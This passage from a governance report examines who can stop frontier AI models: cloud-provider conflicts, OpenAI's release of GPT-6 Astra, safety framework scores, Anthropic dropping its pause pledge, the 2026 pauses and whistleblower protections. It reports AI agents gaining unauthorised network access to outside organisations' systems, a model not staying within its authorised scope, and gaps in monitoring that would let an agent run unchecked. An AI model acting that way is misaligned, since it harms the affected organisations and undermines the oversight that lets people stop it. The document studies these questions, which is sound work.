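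Outsiders can still gain access to a model released to only a few organisations. Lowenkron and Anderson (2026) report in *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* that a small group of unauthorised users in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release. Each additional recipient helps to repair more software but also adds another place where access can leak.

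### When the gatekeeper is also an investor and a rival

Google would face a severe conflict of interest if the law required it to report on Anthropic, because it is Anthropic's investor, supplier and rival. For example, Google's cloud staff might have to report that Anthropic had started a training run much larger than the one it had declared.

As an investor in Anthropic, Google has a financial reason not to report the company. A report that cut Anthropic's share price by 10% would take about $15 billion off Google's $149 billion stake. SB 1047 would have capped the civil penalty for a cloud operator that neglected its duties at $50,000 for a first violation and $10 million in total for related violations. The $15 billion loss would be about 1,500 times that $10 million maximum.

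Because Google competes with Anthropic, it has a reason to report too much. A suspension would delay a competing model and free scarce chips for Google or another customer. Even a routine check could reveal when Anthropic was training its next model and how large it would be. A regulator would therefore learn little if Google reported nothing, and could not take a warning from Google at face value.

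A precise legal duty would reduce this problem by leaving Google less to decide. If every provider had to report every training run above a fixed number of operations, reporting a customer would not imply wrongdoing, and failures to report would be easy to prove. Penalties would have to be large enough to matter to a company of Google's size. Lawmakers would need to update the threshold as training became cheaper. A low threshold would produce many reports about harmless work.

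Google could also put the checks in a separate compliance unit that shares nothing with its investment staff or its AI lab. Banks use similar barriers between departments that advise companies and departments that trade those companies' shares. The unit would need its own managers, pay that did not depend on Anthropic's share price, and outside inspection. These measures would cost money, and the unit's staff would still work for Google, which could weaken the unit later.

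The strongest remedy is to have cloud providers report measurements to a public authority and leave the decisions to that authority. It would combine reports from several providers and order a suspension if necessary. Google would carry out the suspension but could not start one for its own benefit. The authority could also collect the same figures from Google's own lab. SB 1047 proposed a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and included a useful safeguard that barred members from having a financial interest in a company they regulated. But the officials who appointed the members could also dismiss them.

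A public authority would need technical staff and the ability to act within hours. BIS already has too few resources to police smuggling well, according to Transformer. A public authority may also have its own conflicts of interest. When the White House opposed wider access to Mythos, the administration was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models and wanted to protect the government's own supply. The authority would therefore need published criteria, written reasons for each decision and a fast appeal to a court, even though an appeal could delay an urgent shutdown. One compromise would let an emergency order take effect immediately but expire after a few days unless a judge extends it.

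Until such an authority exists, a lab's contract with its cloud provider is the main safeguard against misuse of the provider's power. The contract should list the grounds for suspension and the people at the provider who may see data about training runs. It should also name the person at each company who must be available at any hour when the provider wants to stop a model.

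## Deciding inside the company whether to train, release or stop

A lab's own executives make nearly all the decisions to train or release a model, although a cloud provider or a government can cut off a dangerous one from outside. Most leading labs describe how they make these decisions in a safety framework, a published set of rules that links a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it needs. Staff usually test the model and report the results, an internal group may then give advice, and an executive decides. The board or one of its committees may be able to reverse the decision.

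### How OpenAI decided to release Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was the company's first model at the Critical level of cybersecurity capability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that amplifies existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open new routes.

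On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. After more automated tests and expert assessments, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the capability on 1 September. It also reported that when testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, about 85 of every 1,000 such requests would get past Astra's refusals, and other filters would have to catch them.

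Under the framework, staff put results like these into a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. They send both to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments. The group can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its protections, but it can't stop a release, because OpenAI's leadership may reject its advice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that the leadership may also decide without the group. According to Stokel-Walker, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternate makes the final decision.

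The board's Safety and Security Committee can then reverse the decision or order a different course. The framework presents this review as optional, so a release seems to go ahead unless the committee intervenes. The right of approval in OpenAI's agreement with California would be stronger, but its terms are not public.

OpenAI published a good deal about the tests on Astra but very little about the decision. *Path to Astra* concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It does not name the person who reached that conclusion, give the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, mention the board committee or compare the results with a pass mark. Stelling and colleagues found that no company sets a measurable threshold for safeguards against misuse, such as letting through fewer than 1% of attempts to trick a model. Astra's refusals alone would not have met a 1%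 threshold, so OpenAI would have had to show that its other filters brought the rate below 1%.

The framework also commits OpenAI to halt development at the Critical threshold if its safeguards fall short. This commitment never automatically triggered a halt for Astra. From 7 August, OpenAI continued some work on the model under stricter controls and paused the rest. On 1 September, it announced in a single statement that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough. A firmer rule would start the halt when a company can no longer rule out that a model has reached the threshold, since that is when the company knows least about the danger.

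### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The table compares the three companies. The details for Anthropic's officers come from its policy of May 2025, which it has since rewritten.

| Stage | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal advice | Safety Advisory Group: advises | Feedback from staff and outside experts, with no standing committee: advises | Not named in the current framework |
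| Executive decision | Chief executive or alternate: stop authority | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer together: stop authority | An "appropriate governance function", not named |
| Board | Safety and Security Committee: stop authority over releases | Full board: stop authority; safety and risk committee: powers unclear | Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee: general oversight |
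| Body above the board | OpenAI Foundation: can replace directors | The trust: receives reports and can replace its four directors, but cannot stop a model itself | None |

Anthropic's responsible scaling officer approves decisions to train or release a model and also oversees whether the company follows its responsible scaling policy. The officer is therefore partly responsible for checking decisions he or she helped make. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, one of its seven founders. His standing as a founder lets him speak frankly to the chief executive, but he also has a fortune in the company's shares.

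Under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and the officer told the board and the trust beforehand about a decision to release a model, and sent them the report on the model's safeguards. That gave the directors time to object. The board now also has a safety and risk committee, whose members, according to KSL, are Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. The trust elected both, so the committee gives the trust's directors a regular place in discussions of safety. The committee's power to order anything is less clear. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen an explicit mandate in the prospectus to leave release decisions to the board.

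The second version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that could review a model's safety. The third version, from September 2025, replaced their names with the phrase in the table. The councils may still do the same work, but readers of the current framework can't tell who would stop a model or whom to hold responsible if nobody did.

### The three lines in a lab

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk among three groups, known as the three lines.

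| Line | Who would do it in a lab | Work on a new model | Who they should report to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: operating teams | The researchers, engineers and product managers who build the model | Test it, fit the safeguards and take responsibility for the risk | Chief executive |
| Second: risk function | A chief risk officer and staff who build nothing | Set limits, question the tests and recommend or order a stop | Chief executive, with direct access to the board |
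| Third: internal audit | Auditors who neither build models nor set limits | Check that the other two lines followed the rules and reported bad results | A board committee |

The arrangement is useful because people with no stake in a launch review it before and after. That could have helped OpenAI in 2026. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers on its operating teams saw some of the agents' unauthorised network traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A risk function responsible for collecting such clues from every team might have put them together sooner, though this is easier to say in hindsight.

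None of the three companies clearly has all three lines. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does second-line work, but its members are company leaders who may run teams whose models they review. Anthropic's scaling officer has duties in both the first and second lines. Stelling and colleagues found no mention of internal audit in OpenAI's framework and only vague references to it in the other two companies' frameworks.

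Having three lines of defence does not guarantee that controls will work either. A British parliamentary commission on banking standards found in 2013 that banks' controls had failed despite them, partly because the staff who earned the revenue dominated those who checked them. The same could easily happen at a lab, where a risk officer would have to overrule the best-known researchers, who build the models.

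### Scoring twelve safety frameworks

In a study first published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, measured how much of this structure companies promise in writing. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Each criterion gets one of seven scores, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. Firm promises ("we will") score higher than optional ones ("we may consider"). The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. OpenAI scored 32%, 28%, 38% and 35% on these groups, for an overall score of 33%. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

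A company that copied the best practice for every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance. The median governance score was only 20%, the widest such gap in the four groups of criteria. This suggests that companies mostly know how to govern risk better but have not adopted what others already promise. For risk analysis, even the best practices combined would score only 39%, so some of the necessary methods may not exist yet.

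| What the framework should provide | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to proceed | 75% | 75% | At least 50% |
| A senior risk officer | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| People whose job is to challenge management | 50% | 25% | 10% or less |
| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 10% |
| Oversight by a board risk committee | 90% | 25% | 10% or less |
| All governance criteria | 35% | 49% | 12% |

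OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90% on board committees. Anthropic came third with 25%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less. The study therefore counts three companies as overseen by a board-level risk committee. But Anthropic had no designated committee when the researchers scored it, and earned its 25% because its whole board approved the policy and received safety reports.

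These scores measure published text, and a company may do more or less than it writes. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. A company with careful staff but a short document would score too low. A company could also score well for defining a danger threshold, even if it set the threshold far too high. Naver's 90% comes from a sentence that gives final decisions to the board or its risk committee, but a company behind the frontier may seldom have to apply such a rule.

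Some scores also depend on judgement. The researchers tried to limit this by having two colleagues review every score and by publishing their reasons. They disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third. They scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, which considers more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

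The wording still matters, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. That is a small fine for a company like Anthropic, which earned about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million every eight minutes. But a company can avoid the risk of a fine by promising less. In 2025 xAI changed many of its commitments from "would" to "may", and Google DeepMind made its danger thresholds less precise. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, though they acknowledge that a company might weaken its text while improving what it does.

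### Anthropic removes its pledge to pause

Anthropic made the most consequential change to a framework when it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause from version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026. Since 2023 the policy had committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

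The old pledge already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival built equally dangerous models without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. In that case, Anthropic promised to admit the danger publicly and press the US government to act.

Anthropic published long reasons for the new policy, which Stelling and colleagues contrast favourably with the unexplained changes at other companies. One reason is that rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. If a test result would automatically stop a company's most important project, the staff who interpret it will be under pressure to find that the model has not quite crossed the threshold. Another is that a lab that pauses alone may lose its place at the frontier while others build the same models with weaker safeguards. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who want much stronger controls,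 agree that a lone pause could leave the world no safer.

Critics worry that if every company has such a clause and measures its own risk against what its rivals are doing, a single company that lowers its standards gives all the others a reason to follow. The condition about a significant lead is also hard to meet in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. And a pledge gives outsiders little assurance if the company can withdraw it once it becomes expensive.

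Anthropic's 2025 policy required the board to approve changes to the policy and to consult the trust about them. The trustees could have advised against the new policy, but the directors they had elected could not have blocked it by themselves. Those directors became a majority of the board only on 14 April 2026, seven weeks after the new policy took effect.

### The pauses of 2026

Both leading labs voluntarily paused some of their work within months of Transformer's article on the new policy, *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). They did so after their own models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

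OpenAI acted first. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that the July intrusion had caught the company's officials unaware. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its frontier models on research tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that it also moved resources towards safety. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

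In late September OpenAI again halted training of its newest models after more cases of unauthorised behaviour by its agents emerged. Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches ‘extensive’ review after multiple rogue agent incidents* reported that the company would resume training only with additional safeguards and expected to need further pauses. Days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

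After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

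| Decision | Who made it public | What stayed undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, July and August | OpenAI; Mia Glaese, its head of research, briefed reporters | Who ordered it, and whether the Safety and Security Committee was involved |
| OpenAI restarts its largest run, 28 August | OpenAI | How much evidence of safe behaviour was enough |
| OpenAI pauses training of its newest models, September | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Who will judge whether the new safeguards are sufficient |
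| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The Wall Street Journal | Who made the decision, and the full test results |
| Anthropic pauses some training environments, summer | Anthropic | Any part played by the board or the trust |

Executives have spoken for some of these decisions, but nobody has publicly claimed to have ordered one. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* quotes Glaese as saying that OpenAI is committed to higher safety standards even when they affect the pace of its work. She may have made the decision, carried it out or only explained it. OpenAI's two main statements, of 18 August and 1 September, use "we" throughout and don't mention a board committee. There is no public record of a board committee ordering any of the pauses at either company. Anthropic's safety and risk committee, which became widely known through the October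 prospectus, may not have existed in August.

The committees may have acted in private. Zico Kolter testified in May that OpenAI's committee had requested two delays, so it can intervene without an announcement at the time. Still, the simplest reading of the evidence is that managers stopped their own projects, and at OpenAI the people who can end a pause also appear to be the people who began it. The managers deserve credit for giving up time in a race, and their decisions show that a lab can stop without an oversight body forcing it to. They do not show what would happen if the chief executive wanted to continue and the committee disagreed.

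OpenAI also now uses automated monitors to examine what its more capable models do during training and tests that involve tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which few other parts of the framework do.

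It has weaknesses, though. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so in the worst case an agent could run for an hour before anyone stopped it. The word "expected" is also weaker than "required", and the published rule names three teams but doesn't specify who decides if the security team wants to stop and the research team does not. OpenAI could settle this by letting any of the teams pause the activity on its own. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that rocket launches work this way, with every station asked in turn and a single "no-go" enough to hold the launch.

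### The "Who can say no?" test

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or limit the action in time to change the outcome. Those people must also face consequences if they fail to do so. By this definition, a committee that learns of a release from the news has no control, whatever powers its charter gives it.

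They want every lab to publish its answers to three questions:

1. Which people inside the lab have the power to refuse, and who is responsible if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders check the lab's decisions, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What will the lab do once AI systems help to build new ones too quickly for people to check them?

Each answer must include a person, a date, a number and a way to stop that somebody has used or tested. The table applies these criteria to OpenAI, using information that was public by early December 2026.

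| Question | Person | Date | Number | Stop used or tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | Altman or an alternate decides; Kolter chairs the committee that can halt a release | October 2025, when OpenAI signed its agreement with California | Two delays requested; no count of decisions changed after a challenge | Yes, but with nobody named as having ordered it |
| Outside | Nobody who can halt a model directly | None | None | None |
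| Speed | Nobody named | August 2026, when OpenAI announced its new monitoring | 30 minutes to clear an alarm; no figure for checking a whole model | Several pauses, but no published line that triggers one |

The paper counts a response with a missing element as no answer. OpenAI comes close on the first question and fails the other two. California can sue OpenAI for breaking their agreement, but a lawsuit is a slow way to stop a training run. OpenAI has also promised to give outside evaluators access to its systems, but access would not give them the power to halt those systems.

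For the third question, the authors propose that labs publish two times for every new model: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team took to complete a predefined review. Suppose a lab builds a model every four months and its only review team needs six months for each. After two years, the lab would have built six models and the team would have reviewed three. The authors call the unfinished checks "review debt". Neither time proves that a model is safe, since a long review can be a bad one. The lab should therefore also state in advance which checks it must finish before it starts the next model.

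The test has limits that its authors mostly admit. A named person who would take all the blame for a disaster may choose whatever is easiest to defend, as a surgeon might protect his record by refusing the sickest patients. The authors therefore want reviewers to judge whether a decision was reasonable on the evidence available, even if it turned out badly. Counting stops can also mislead, because many stops may result from a vigilant committee or from careless engineers. They think it is more informative to count the decisions that changed after someone challenged them. Three of the four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in labs adopting the idea.

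A lab could meet much of the standard without slowing down or revealing anything about its models. OpenAI, for example, could publish who approved Astra, when the Safety and Security Committee reviewed it (if it did), and how many times the Safety Advisory Group's advice changed a decision in 2026.

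## Making it safe for employees to object

A board committee can halt a dangerous model only if it hears about the danger in time, and the staff who train and test the model are the most likely to notice it. Outside directors work part-time, regulators mostly see what a company sends them, and much of the evidence is in logs that only employees can open. OpenAI's engineers saw some of its agents' unauthorised traffic two months before the July 2026 audit.

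Employees usually try to raise a problem inside the company first. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator that protects investors, pays awards to people who report wrongdoing. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* cites SEC data showing that three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to address their concerns internally.

### What keeps employees silent

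Much of a lab employee's pay comes in shares that vest, meaning the employee earns them in stages by staying. Suppose Anthropic grants an engineer 48,000 shares that vest evenly over four years. At the offering price of $83, they are worth about $4 million. If the engineer resigns or loses the job after one year, they forfeit about $3 million of that.

Contracts are another obstacle. Confidentiality agreements forbid staff to reveal company secrets, and non-disparagement agreements forbid them to criticise the company, even truthfully. Labs have a good reason for confidentiality, since a leaked model design could help rivals or criminals, but a safety reason for banning criticism is much harder to find.

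An employee who objects may also struggle to find similar work in such a small industry. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports staff at AI companies, says in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that a promise not to retaliate may offer little protection in court if the employment contract still allows such dismissals.

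AIWI also cites research that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and warns that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. The figure doesn't establish this, because if most whistleblowers report internally first, they will make up most of the retaliation cases even if reporting to a regulator is just as risky.

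### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had refused to sign, though he said the shares at stake were about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. OpenAI removed it from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from the promise.

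A second complaint followed in July. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* describes a letter to the SEC alleging that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower awards and could penalise them for raising concerns with federal regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop staff from going to regulators. In October 2024 it became the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy.

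So employees' objections changed a company's decision, but only after some had left and the press had reported the story. The reform also protects only vested shares, so the engineer in the example above would still lose $3 million by resigning.

### What a working channel needs

A channel for objections needs six parts. The table compares them with OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which AIWI considers the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company has published.

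| Part | What OpenAI promises | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An independent recipient | A compliance team reviews safety concerns with subject experts | Proof that the team is independent of executives and company lawyers |
| Anonymity | A phone and web line that lets the team reply without learning who wrote | Outside the EU, a rule that the team needs consent before revealing a name |
| A deadline for an answer | For misconduct, a reply within two business days and an update within 30 days | Any deadline for safety concerns |
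| Access to the board | The compliance team may pass a concern to the Safety and Security Committee | A way for the employee to go to the committee directly, or to appeal |
| Protection from retaliation | Discipline for anyone who retaliates against a report made in good faith | A clear statement that employees can enforce the promise in court |
| A route to a regulator | Staff may go to any outside authority without telling OpenAI, including California's attorney general | Little, on paper |

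The missing deadline matters because OpenAI's policy treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. A report of misconduct leads to an investigation with deadlines, while a safety concern leads to a review, without deadlines, of whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The policy expressly says this review is not a formal investigation. An employee's complaint that OpenAI has broken its own safety framework could fall under either heading, because the policy lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as a safety concern and intentional violations of AI safety policies as misconduct.

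Anthropic's published policy is narrower. According to AIWI, it covers breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and offers a hotline run by an outside firm. It also treats internal reports of such breaches as legally protected, although AIWI could not tell which law Anthropic had in mind. The narrow scope matters more now that Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause, because an engineer who thinks the company should pause can no longer report its failure to do so as a breach of that pledge. Anthropic has gone further on exit agreements than OpenAI did before 2024. Its May 2025 safety policy promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

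Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies by January 2026. xAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had one but kept it private. A private policy may work well, but someone deciding whether to join xAI cannot check this before signing a contract.

### Which dangers the law covers

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. This is a serious limitation in AI, where an employee may see a danger that no law yet prohibits.

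| Law | Status | Whom an employee may tell | Danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | The attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company with authority over the employee or the matter | Covered if it is specific, substantial and catastrophic |
| EU whistleblower directive | In force, and extended to breaches of the AI Act from August 2026 | The company, an authority and, in limited cases, the public | Not covered directly |
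| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal) | A bill, not enacted by January 2026 | Federal authorities, Congress, or a supervisor | Covered if it is substantial and specific |
| SEC whistleblower rules | In force, with wider protection at listed companies | The SEC and, at a listed company, a supervisor | Not covered unless the company misled investors |

SB 53 comes closest to filling the gap. It protects employees who report activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion in property, in a single incident. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But these rights belong only to staff whose job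 is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A billing engineer who found the same evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy does not mention four of the related duties: monthly updates to the person who reported, quarterly reports to officers and directors, an annual notice of employees' rights, and a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all four in practice, and its policy opens the channel to everyone who works for the company, which is more than the law requires.

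To be protected by the EU's whistleblower directive, an employee must normally connect the danger to a breach of EU law. That may not be hard, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignored a serious danger would probably be in breach. The directive also requires companies to give feedback on reports within three months, and it covers former staff, job applicants and contractors. Unlike California's SB 53, it protects people who go to the press if, for example, they reasonably believe the danger to the public is imminent.

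The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would offer much of this nationwide. It would protect staff who report a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Employees could win reinstatement and double back pay.

Anthropic's staff gained some protection when the company listed in November 2026. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in larger cases, but the Supreme Court has held that the Act protects only people who report to the SEC from retaliation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud to a supervisor. Both laws are meant to protect investors. An employee could report a misleading statement if Anthropic told shareholders that a safeguard worked when its tests showed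 the opposite. But there might be nothing to report if the prospectus had already warned of the danger, however serious it was.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had allowed to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had written a proposal that companies should not adopt designs that hide a model's reasoning from people, and had discussed it with a board member. Wang had campaigned for slower development.

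*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, describes what led to the dismissals. After a news site published details of Astra's design, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR. Greenblatt and all three researchers deny leaking secrets.

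Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired over how he communicated with METR, and The Indian Express quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". Wang says she was told she was fired for opening an executive's email, which she describes as a mistake that she reported at once. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI says each of them broke its policies more than once, and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. In a statement quoted by Financial Express, the company refers to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers have described, but gives no details.

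Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have had evidence of a leak that it could not publish without revealing more secrets. But by the researchers' account, it gave them nothing in writing, so they had no specific accusation to answer. In April 2024 it had dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak that he also disputed.

The case also shows that a researcher can have a legal right to object and still lose their job for discussing the objection with the outside expert best able to judge it. Both OpenAI's policy and SB 53 leave this gap. The policy protects people who raise concerns but lists the use of "non-approved communication channels" as misconduct, and OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, the messaging app the researchers used. SB 53 might protect Balesni's conversation with a director if he could show that hidden reasoning posed a specific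 and catastrophic danger. It would not protect a conversation with METR, which is neither a public authority nor part of the company.

Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah argue that outside evaluation cannot work if a company can dismiss the staff who talk to the evaluators. Koch leads AIWI and is not neutral, but the point holds even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, because the remaining staff cannot check it.

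A company could make it safer for employees to object by giving them a written list of what they may tell an evaluator. Anthropic did something similar in October, when it told employees to share information with METR except in categories such as model architectures. A company could also have an independent director review the dismissal of anyone who had recently raised a safety concern. The director would see the confidential evidence and give the employee written reasons.

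### Jacob Coxon and other public resignations

An employee who has given up on internal channels can resign and explain why. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic did so within a week in February 2026. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September attracted the most attention. Mint reports that his post on X, which accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", had more than 125 million views.

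People believed Coxon partly because leaving cost him money. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that staff had to stay six before any shares vested. He therefore left with no Anthropic shares. He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he kept a financial interest in the industry.

Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He objected to the race itself, which he thought would eventually force companies to cut corners. A hotline for reporting policy breaches could have done little about that complaint. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. It is to Anthropic's credit that a senior employee could say so, although his agreement did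 not stop the race.

Days later, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman endorsed slowing the pace of frontier development. Coxon's post probably helped, but in July staff across the industry had signed a letter calling for a slowdown, and METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had appeared in August. The effect of his resignation is hard to separate from the effects of the letter and the report.

Employees who resign also lose influence within the company. According to Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, left in the autumn of 2026 and blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule. He could then speak more freely but could no longer insist on including a sentence in the next report. Public statements can still help the authorities. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction,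 Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026, quotes current and former staff on the risk of losing control of AI.

### Employee power in both directions

Employees have sometimes changed a company's decisions without leaving. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. The protest succeeded because many employees joined it, Google feared losing them, and the contract was small compared with Google's other business.

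A more recent example concerns a dangerous model, but the evidence is weaker. In the summer of 2026, Korbak told colleagues at OpenAI that METR would not get enough access to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI then allowed a limited inquiry and put him on the team that worked with METR. His objection may have won METR more access, or OpenAI may have planned the same inquiry anyway.

Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that pressure from staff works because labs worry about recruiting and keeping talented people. His main example also shows that a company can avoid this pressure when its staff don't know its plans. Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal law that would have made it hard for the government to halt training, and few employees could object because most had not seen it. Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the draft only after the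 public criticized it.

The same power can work against safety, as it did when OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023 unless the board reinstated Altman. Employees' shares make this more likely. If delaying a model cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, the engineer with 48,000 shares would lose about $400,000 on paper, counting unvested shares. Most employees may sincerely care about the mission and still find reasons to think the model is ready. An employee who disagrees may then be opposing colleagues as well as managers.

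A good channel must work for an employee who objects alone. This is the best argument for direct access to the board, because a single warning can't attract attention by its size, as a petition can, and may depend on who reads it. The company could also reduce the financial cost of objecting by letting shares continue to vest for a year after an employee leaves over a safety concern that an independent reviewer considers genuine. Some people would abuse this to keep their shares after an ordinary dispute, so the reviewer would need access to the evidence and the power to reject claims.

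## Checking the company from outside

An outside evaluator can publish a criticism that might cost an employee a job. This helps only if the company does not control the evaluator in some other way. Five questions are worth asking about any outside check:

1. Who chooses and pays the checker?
2. What may the checker see?
3. What standard does it apply?
4. What may it publish?
5. What happens when it disagrees with the company?

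### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have lasting, almost employee-level access to a company's systems. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams.

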